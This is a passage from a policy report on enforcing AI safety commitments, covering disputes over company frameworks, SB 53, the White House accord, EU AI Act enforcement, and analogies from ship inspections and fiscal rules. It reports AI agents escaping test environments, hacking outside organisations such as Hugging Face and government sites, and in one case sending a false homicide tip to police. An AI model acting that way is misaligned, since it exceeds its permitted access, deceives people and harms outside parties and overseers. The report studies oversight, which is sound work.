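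A fair panel would first check whether xAI's framework already exempted coding models when the model was released. If so, xAI kept a weak promise, but if xAI added the exemption only after the model had failed, it broke its promise within days. No panel ever checked this. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the threshold.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, gives a timeline. On 3 April a Google executive said the company had published no model card, the document that describes how it built and tested a model, because it considered the release experimental. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added that outside testers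 had taken part, without naming them.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed PauseAI's open letter, which called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had tested Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it in March.

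Google's delay in publishing its safety report probably did not break the Seoul commitments, because they set no deadline for publishing one. They require companies to assess risks before deployment, but a late report doesn't prove that the testing was late. Even PauseAI claims only that Google broke the spirit of this promise.

PauseAI's stronger complaint concerns the promise to explain how governments take part in assessing models. Because the promise includes the words "if at all", a company may involve no government, but it can hardly refuse to say whether it did. In April, Google would not tell reporters whether the institute had tested the model. Google could argue that the promise required only a general description of its process, not an answer for each model. It probably fell short, but a reasonable panel could have cleared it.

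The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name its outside testers. Each of these changes would have made the next dispute easier to settle.

Other companies did similar or worse things that year and met a milder reaction.

| Release in 2025 | Safety report | Company's explanation | Most visible criticism |
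|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Six pages, 22 days after release | The release was experimental | Open letter from 60 British lawmakers |
| Meta, Llama 4 | About as brief as Google's | None reported | AI safety researchers |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | None | Not a frontier model | Press coverage |
| xAI, Grok 4 | None at release | None reported | Researchers at rival companies |

### California's SB 53

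California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so compliance is no longer only a voluntary commitment. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as having high capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) at that level, and OpenAI's safety report acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work alone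 for long periods. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, did not find the wording ambiguous.

A spokesperson for California's attorney general told Fortune (2026) only that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The office's later announcements about OpenAI concern hacking incidents.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a second accusation that the Midas Project made in September. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had committed to publish risk assessments, including on the loss of control over its models, and had not done so for its Astra models. This should be easier to settle than the first accusation, because anyone can check whether the assessments are public. But OpenAI may again dispute what its framework required, and no regulator has publicly ruled on the accusation.

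Google faced a similar complaint in February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. Google's framework calls for a new evaluation after any "material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that the update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that it had run further safety tests before the launch. It did not publish those tests at the time, so outsiders could not check them.

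In these disputes, the companies mostly accepted the facts but denied that the promise covered the model. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not at the frontier, and xAI said its model was for coding. Some of these replies may be right, but each company gave its reply after critics complained, when it already knew which interpretation would clear it. A coalition could avoid this by treating every new model as covered unless the company asked for an exemption before release.

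The size of the fine is another weakness. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day. The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, would equal about 26 minutes of that revenue. Even if California were certain to detect and punish a breach, the fine would deter only breaches worth less than $1 million to the company. A company that would lose 1% of a week's revenue by delaying a release would save almost $4 million by breaking its promise. A court might count several violations in one release, but the law leaves this unclear.

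OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, after opposing it as a bill (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). As a company under investigation, OpenAI had an obvious interest in looking cooperative, and it may also have wanted its rivals to face the same costs.

### Anthropic rewrites its pledge

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to add certain safeguards or pause development if a model reached certain capabilities. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause if the company could not meet the safety thresholds.

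Gallagher reports two reasons that people at Anthropic gave. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

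Karnofsky's reason deserves more weight than it usually gets. Under the old policy, Anthropic ran the test, judged the result and bore the consequences of a bad one. If a borderline result could honestly be judged either way, calling it safe would spare the company an expensive pause, and outsiders could not tell whether that was why the company did so. But this is also an argument for letting someone else judge the test, which would have preserved the pledge.

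Kaplan's reason is the assurance problem from the testing example, which a pledge that binds only one company can't solve. Gallagher agrees that the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic.

Critics had expected the change. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for training runs won't accept long delays. Gallagher's sharper criticism concerns SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. The law makes companies follow whatever they write in their compliance documents, which gives them a reason to write less. Just before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it, so the detailed promises stayed outside the law.

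Gallagher cites Dean Ball, a policy analyst, who argues that SB 53 is stronger for leaving standards to technologists, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best ones. His argument is more convincing if companies cannot weaken their standards whenever they like.

It is unclear whether the revision broke the Seoul commitments. Anthropic and 15 other companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. But under the same text, a company's approach to meeting the commitments, including that one, "may evolve in the future" if the company publicly gives its reasons, which Anthropic did. A critic could argue that this lets a company change how it keeps a promise, but not drop it. The wording supports either reading, though the revision looks more like an openly rewritten promise than a breach.

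OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges similar to Anthropic's by July 2026. A coalition that wanted to prevent this could require six months' notice before any member weakened a pledge, and hold models already in training to the old version. A company could still change its pledge, but not in order to release a particular model.

### Models that reached outside systems

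In 2026, AI models that several companies were testing entered computer systems without permission. At the end of September, Mascellino listed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but none by Google. An OpenAI spokesperson later said that every major AI lab had identified the same problem.

| Company | Disclosure | Delay it imposed on itself | Outside consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack in July and contact with government websites in September, with technical and outside reports on the attack | Postponed its newest model in late September | Letter from state attorneys general, subpoenas from California and the Federal Trade Commission, lawsuit by California |
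| Anthropic | Four cases by September | At least six weeks on training its next model, announced in November | Subpoena from the Federal Trade Commission |
| Meta | A testing incident, by early August | None reported | None reported |

The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to compare. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its launch over safety concerns, but this may not have been a response to one incident. Anthropic's delay came months after its disclosures. No coalition asked for either delay, and nobody outside the companies decided when it would end.

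Authorities acted against OpenAI much faster than regulators usually do. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and others wrote that OpenAI had "failed to confirm" that its testing environment was isolated. California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of that month. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents.

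California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which Attorney General Rob Bonta called "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments. The state wants a court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the alleged conduct (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

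OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem the whole industry shares. If he is right, California is enforcing selectively. But the state can point out that the attack in OpenAI's case lasted more than two days and involved hundreds of AI agents, and it also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its questions. Severity and obstruction are both legitimate grounds for treating OpenAI more harshly than the other two companies. One lawsuit can't show whether enforcement is selective, because a prosecutor choosing at random among the three companies would pick OpenAI one time in three.

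Later conduct may give a better comparison. In October, Anthropic's models tried to access government sites, and one sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. If California found similar oversight failures at Anthropic and did nothing, OpenAI's complaint would look much stronger.

The state's count of at least 80 incidents also seems to come from OpenAI. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the attorney general's office says the company admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. This count isn't comparable with Anthropic's four, because Anthropic counted only cases in which a model entered someone else's system. In its complaint, the state criticizes OpenAI for answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly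 available information". No court has tested any of California's allegations.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 was partly a response to these incidents. Its six signatories agreed to four layers of control over their most advanced models. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

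Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Read literally, a company breaks this promise whenever one of its models does what OpenAI's agents did in July, but the promise could also be read as requiring only controls that aim to prevent this. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it does not specify a penalty or who decides which reading applies.

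Officials and company representatives met on 3 December to set dates. Besides the deadlines for auditors and board committees, each company is to announce by the end of December how it will put its internal controls in place, and to set minimum internal standards for them by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. Because each company will have its own standards, one could pass its audit despite a problem that would cause another to fail.

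No company appears to have named an auditor for the accord by the time of that meeting, though Anthropic and OpenAI already had embedded evaluators who might fill the role. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually make the audits comparable, but none had appeared.

The government's own work on the subject is at an equally early stage. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due in 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Because no audit report is due yet, the lack of formal accusations under the accord is weak evidence that the companies are keeping it.

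### Broken promises as consumer deception

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company uses it to win customers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. If a company advertises that it tests every model before release but doesn't, it could be liable for the false claim even though no law required the tests.

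The commission has long used this theory against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2012 it finalized a privacy settlement with Facebook that included no fine but put the company under an order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception under section 5, so its penalties rise with repeat violations, much like Ostrom's graduated sanctions, though the increase can be very large.

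The deception theory is hard to apply to some AI promises. The Seoul signatories made their promises to governments, so the commission would have to show that ordinary customers relied on them. A promise does not become deceptive just because the company later changes its mind. The commission would need evidence that the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept advertising it after breaking it. Anthropic announced its revision openly, so customers who signed up afterwards can hardly claim that the old pledge misled them.

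Vague wording also makes deception harder to prove, since few customers could say what "may consider" had led them to expect. A company that makes no public promises can't deceive anyone by breaking them. If companies could be punished only for deception, they would learn to make fewer promises. The ban on unfair practices partly fills this gap because it doesn't require a broken promise. It instead requires substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

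The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, the commission had taken early steps in the inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause.

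Engadget reports that the commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing materials. The marketing request suggests that investigators are comparing what the companies claimed with what they did. The commission also reportedly planned to question top executives and later send demands to other AI companies. It has announced no violations or penalties. Ferguson sits on the White House's AI task force, so he helps promote the industry his agency is investigating.

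The states have gone further. California is suing OpenAI, alleging that its safety promises were deceptive, and the case is the most direct test so far of whether a court will punish a broken safety promise. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users, under a state deceptive-practices law with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The total could be large if a court counted each misled user as a separate violation.

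### Were the sanctions selective?

| Case | Who raised it | Status | Official response | Known cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six missing Seoul frameworks, 2025 | Midas Project | Proven by the missing documents | None known | Poor grades |
| xAI's late framework, 2025 | Midas Project | Proven by its own dates | None known | Criticism |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | PauseAI and 60 lawmakers | Disputed | None known | Bad press |
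| Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | Midas Project | Disputed | None known | Little |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Midas Project | Disputed | A general statement from California | Bad press |
| Astra risk assessments, 2026 | Midas Project | Unresolved | None known | Bad press |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2026 | Midas Project and other critics | Openly rewritten | None known | Criticism |
| OpenAI's escaped agents, 2026 | OpenAI, then state officials | Incidents admitted, illegality untested | Subpoenas and a lawsuit | Legal costs |

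No coalition is known to have sanctioned a member in any of these cases. The Frontier Model Forum has not announced any warnings, and the signatories of the Seoul and White House commitments had no organisation that could issue one. The Forum's members may have complained to one another in private. The closest a rival came to enforcement in public was one Anthropic researcher's criticism of xAI, which had no reported consequences for xAI.

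The coalitions have no sanctions on record, so there are no cases to compare for favouritism. The chance that a coalition punishes a known breach, *q* in the earlier formula, is close to zero for both Google and the smallest signatory. Governments began to penalise companies only in 2026, almost entirely under general laws that would have applied even if the companies had made no commitments.

Public criticism was uneven. The Midas Project, a small non-profit that mostly watches large American companies, raised six of the eight cases, so the record depends heavily on what it chose to watch. PauseAI's campaign in Britain had a local reason to pick Google, whose AI laboratory has its headquarters in London. Some of this focus makes sense, because a lapse at a company with a leading model can do more harm. But xAI was also building leading models, and its missing report on Grok 4 did not prompt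 a letter from 60 lawmakers. Mistral published no framework, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

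## How regional bodies enforce shared rules

The European Union can fine companies, which none of the coalitions behind those cases could do. It can also demand documents from an AI company and keep its models off the European market, even if the company never signed anything. A company can resign from the Frontier Model Forum, but it would have to give up its European customers to avoid the EU's rules.

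A regional body's members are states, though, and a government may protect a company it regards as a national champion. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed that developers of the most general AI models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, were two of Europe's few developers of such models. The final law still imposed binding duties on developers of these models.

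A company may also benefit from its choice of where to set up its main European base. Under the EU's data protection law, the authority in that country leads the case, and many American technology companies have their base in Ireland. The Irish authority proposed to stop Meta sending European users' data to the United States without fining it. In 2023 a board of all the national authorities overruled the Irish authority and required it to impose a fine, which came to €1.2 billion.

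The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office supervises these models directly, while national authorities handle most other AI systems. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Governments don't vote on the Commission's fines under the Act, though they can lobby the Commission or change the law.

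### The code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting duties that the AI Act imposes. Independent experts wrote its three chapters. Under the transparency chapter, companies document their models on a standard form, and under the copyright chapter, they adopt a policy for respecting copyright when collecting training data.

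The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Signatories write a safety framework and assess four named risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. They also promise to report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Compliance with these deadlines is much easier to check than compliance with the "may consider" wording in many company frameworks.

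About two dozen companies were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three chapters of the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta was the only member of the Frontier Model Forum that refused to sign any of the chapters, arguing that the code went far beyond the AI Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the list.

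Companies that refuse to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act. Both Meta, which refused, and OpenAI, which signed, must assess and reduce the systemic risks of any model above the threshold that they offer in Europe. OpenAI can point to the code to show how it does this, while Meta has to show that it complies in some other way. xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies either to have signed or to comply with the three chapters by other means.

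Signing the code mainly changes how the AI Office supervises a company. The Commission said in 2025 that it would focus on whether signatories were following the code. Companies that hadn't signed could expect more requests for information, because the AI Office would know less about what they were doing. These requests raise the chance, *d*, that a non-signatory's breach is discovered, but enforcement is still consistent if a proven breach brings the same penalty whether or not the company signed.

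Signing the code may also affect the penalty. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, and the Commission has suggested that they may justify a smaller one. Any company can sign, so this leniency follows a general rule. But a signatory that fails to report an incident has broken a promise as well as the law, and one could argue that it deserves a larger fine, as the sworn officials of Raalterwoold did.

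### From a question to a fine

The AI Office can learn of a breach from insiders or from business customers. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a tool that lets engineers, contractors and compliance staff report anonymously. Companies that build products on another company's model can also lodge a complaint against that company. The AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover model developers' duties, so ordinary users and campaign groups have no similar formal route, unlike under the British drug industry's code.

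The Commission's mildest formal step is a request for information, which must state its legal basis and set a deadline. A company that doesn't comply, or that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, can be fined for that alone, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure. Testers may get access to everything an employee can see, including the model's weights, and the Commission can make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers tried. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must look at their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Accenture's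 joint business with Anthropic would count against appointing it.

The Commission can then require the company to comply or to reduce a risk. The company may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the danger is urgent and there is initial evidence of a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. This power resembles the emergency hold suggested earlier for a coalition, except that the company has to obey.

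As a last step, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. It must first send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and, on request, give access to the file. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose the fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

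Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion could save €4 million by skipping a required test. The maximum fine would be €600 million, so even a 1% chance of receiving it would outweigh the saving. But the Commission's fines must be proportionate, and few companies would expect the maximum. If the likely fine were €30 million, the chance of paying it would have to exceed about 13% to outweigh the saving.

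The fixed maximum of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, it is 15% of annual sales, five times the 3% maximum for larger companies. The Commission has discretion to set a lower fine.

### The first four months

The Commission's powers over model developers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers in the EU, dates its first requests for information to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely. The requests were titled "Simple request for information".

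One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said on 9 October that these had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

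On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission also said it was building secure environments for testing models itself (etailment (2026), in *EU-Kommission*). Its panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on 9 October about AI models escaping their developers' control.

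In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. The investigation was probably not a formal proceeding. On 9 November, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that requests for information always come first and that investigations were a possible next step (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

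She also said the Commission had sent both companies further questions on 6 November. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that every company had answered the August requests and that the AI Office was still analysing the replies. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since.

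| Step | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request for information | Leading developers and more than 30 other companies in August; OpenAI and Anthropic again in November |
| Evaluation of a model | None |
| Required correction or binding commitments | None |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |
| Fine | None |

The Commission may not be able to do much more about the summer's incidents. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption covers models that escape during a test. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the companies contest this, the EU's courts will have to decide.

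Capacity also limits enforcement. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before enforcement began. They have to supervise all the leading developers, while METR has six people inside Anthropic alone. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several non-profits point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, and to follow its requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary.

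### Whether the AI Office treats companies alike

It is too early to tell how consistently the AI Office enforces shared rules. It has not publicly completed a case, and the Commission has not publicly named all the companies that received its requests. The little that is known is about which companies were questioned, and that is weaker evidence of consistency than a record of penalties would be.

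Signatories have not faced less scrutiny so far. The only two companies known to have received a second round of questions, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed the whole code. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen also mentioned loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta in her speech to the scientific panel. Meta refused to sign the code, but there is no report that it received the November questions.

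The Commission could defend this choice by citing the severity of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. But those companies also disclosed the most about their incidents, so the burden may again be falling on the most open companies. The Commission could correct for this by sending the same questions about incidents to every developer above the threshold.

The requests about training data went to some companies and not others for a stated reason. A company that had published no summary but had joined the informal talks did not receive a request. This is fair if every company had the same chance to join, and it encourages companies to come forward. Enforcement would become selective if the AI Office let a large developer keep talking for years without publishing anything.

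The AI Act formally treats European and foreign companies the same, because Article 2 applies it to developers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are established (Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline, will be the obvious test of whether the AI Office treats European companies the same in practice. Outsiders don't know whether Mistral received the August safety questions. If it has a model above the threshold, the AI Office should ask it for the same documents it asks OpenAI for.

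The Commission's record under a related law, the Digital Services Act for online platforms, gives a rough idea of what to expect. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach since 2023, but fines for only three companies: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). All three are foreign (two Chinese, one American), but so are most very large platforms, and the Commission has also opened cases against pornography sites based in Cyprus and the Czech Republic.

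Critics call the Commission hesitant. The Commission replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it prefers improving services to imposing fines. It closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta promised improvements such as easier reporting of illegal content. Such settlements can fix problems quickly, but outsiders need to see the terms to judge whether a smaller company would have got the same deal.

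A foreign company may even have an advantage. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In the earlier formula for when a coalition punishes, this threat raises *K*, the cost of retaliation, for punishing an American company but not for punishing Mistral. The Commission might then fine Mistral and spare a large American company, although American critics usually fear the opposite.

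### Ship inspections under the Paris Memorandum

Port inspections provide a longer record of regional enforcement. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, signed in 1982, maritime authorities in Europe, later joined by Canada, inspect foreign ships in their ports against international safety and pollution standards. They can detain a ship with serious defects until the owner fixes them. The memorandum is voluntary, but EU law has since made the inspections compulsory for EU members with ports, much as the AI Act gives legal backing to the code of practice.

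Each port has some reason to be lenient, since a detained ship occupies a berth and its owner may use another port next time. Before 2011, each country aimed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports, and it could have met that target by inspecting well-kept ones.

Since 2011, a shared database has calculated each ship's risk profile from published criteria, including its age and type, the records of its flag state and operating company, and its own defects and detentions over the previous three years. A high-risk ship becomes due for inspection after five to six months, a standard-risk ship after ten to twelve, and a low-risk ship after two to three years. Once a ship is overdue, the next port is supposed to inspect it.

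Repeat offenders face heavier penalties. If a ship's flag has a poor record and the ship is detained three times in three years, it is banned from every port in the region for at least three months. A second ban lasts at least a year and a third at least two, and a ban can become permanent. The regional body also publishes the names of detained and banned ships.

Comparing ports by their detention rates alone can mislead, because a port that inspects more old ships may detain more ships without being stricter. In a hypothetical example, two ports each detain 8% of the old ships they inspect and 2% of the new ones. If old ships make up 70% of inspections at the first port and 20% at the second, the first detains 6.2% of the ships it inspects, almost twice the second's 3.2%.

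In *A global view on port state control* (2007), Sabine Knapp and Philip Hans Franses analysed 183,819 ship inspections from several regions, including the one covered by the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. Even after they adjusted for characteristics such as a ship's age, size and flag, its chance of detention still depended on which country inspected it. Countries also differed in which defects they treated as serious enough to detain a ship.

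Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff found something similar in the Indian Ocean in 2009. They attributed about 40% of the explained differences in detention to the ship's age and 17% to the place of inspection. An inspector may notice rust or a confused crew that aren't in the data, so part of the 17% could reflect real differences between ships.

Those studies used inspections from before the 2011 reform. Armando Graziano and colleagues (2018) studied later inspections in the EU and found that results still differed between countries and depended partly on the number and professional background of the inspectors. Ports use the database to choose which ships to board, but an engineer and a former captain may still disagree about whether a faulty lifeboat winch justifies a detention.

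These differences can also feed back into the risk scores. If one country's inspectors are unusually strict and one flag's ships call there often, more of those ships will be detained. The flag's risk score will then rise, and inspectors everywhere will check its ships more often. An AI regulator that based its audits on past findings could create the same loop.

The inspections seem to help, even though they are uneven. In 2008, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff estimated from Swedish data that a ship had 63% fewer defects at its next inspection. They could not determine whether more uniform treatment would have improved ships further.

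### When states break the rules

The EU's fiscal rules normally require member governments to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. If one doesn't, the Commission can recommend a series of steps that end in a fine, but the Council, where the member governments themselves sit, makes the decisions.

France and Germany both exceeded the EU's deficit limit in 2003, and the European Commission asked the Council to move them one step closer to sanctions. In November the finance ministers suspended both procedures instead. Each country was barred from voting on its own case but could vote on the other's, so recusal did little to stop two large offenders from protecting each other.

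The Council had treated Portugal differently from France and Germany. It opened a procedure against Portugal in 2002, and Portugal brought its reported deficit below 3% with spending cuts and one-off measures, even though its economy shrank in 2003. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain opposed the suspension for France and Germany.

The Commission took the Council to the EU's Court of Justice. In July 2004 the Court annulled the Council's decision to suspend the procedures, but it could not make the Council vote for the next step. In 2005 EU governments rewrote the rules to allow more exceptions.

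After the debt crisis, the EU tried to make sanctions more automatic. Under rules adopted in 2011, certain fines recommended by the Commission take effect unless a large majority of governments votes against them. To see why this matters, suppose that in the earlier example of five members judging a sixth, each votes to punish an ordinary member with a probability of 0.6 and a powerful one with a probability of 0.4.

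| Voting rule | Ordinary member punished | Powerful member punished |
|---|---|---|
| The fine needs four votes in favour | 34% | 9% |
| The fine stands unless four vote against it | 91% | 66% |

The ordinary member is almost four times as likely to be punished as the powerful one under the old type of rule, but less than one and a half times as likely under the reversed rule. The members are equally biased in both cases, but their bias changes fewer outcomes under the reversed rule.

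The first real test came in July 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits. The fines could have reached 0.2% of GDP, roughly €2 billion for Spain. Both governments asked for leniency, the Commission recommended fines of zero, and the Council agreed. The automatic vote started only once the Commission had proposed an amount, so discretion had moved from the governments to the Commission.

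The Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had already damaged its reputation for treating member states equally. When an interviewer asked him that May why France had received so much leeway, he answered "because it is France".

Leniency had an economic defence in each case. Spending cuts can deepen a slump, and Germany's economy was stagnating in 2003. In 2016 about a fifth of Spain's workforce was unemployed, and a fine would have added to the deficit it was meant to punish. Portugal brought its deficit below 3% that year and Spain did so by 2018, both without paying a fine, though economic recovery helped. The defence is weaker for 2003, because Portugal could have made the same argument during its own recession.

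Research suggests that large states later complied less well than small ones, though it can't isolate the effect of sparing France and Germany. Anthony Annett (2006), an economist at the International Monetary Fund, found that the rules had worked better in small countries. Nicole Baerg and Mark Hallerberg (2016) compared the Commission's assessments with the versions the Council adopted and found that powerful states were more successful in getting criticism softened. According to a database kept by the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, overall compliance with the EU's fiscal rules between 1998 and 2019 was only a little over half, though the financial crisis explains some of the breaches.

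France and Germany were both back below the limit by 2007. France then spent 2009 to 2018 in a second procedure, with several extended deadlines, and entered a third in 2024. France's record fits the theory that members comply less when they expect leniency, but its politics and slow growth could also explain it.

The 3% limit still had some effect, even without fines for breaking it. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender, also at the IMF, found that deficits clustered around 3% and that very large ones became rarer. Surpluses also became rarer, which suggests that some governments treated the limit as a target.

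The EU has fined countries under this system only for false figures. Spain paid almost €19 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending, and Austria later paid for similar misreporting in Salzburg. Ministers found it easier to punish a country for false figures than for a disputed economic policy. The AI Office may likewise find it easier to fine a company for a misleading answer than for inadequate safeguards.

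### Applying this to AI

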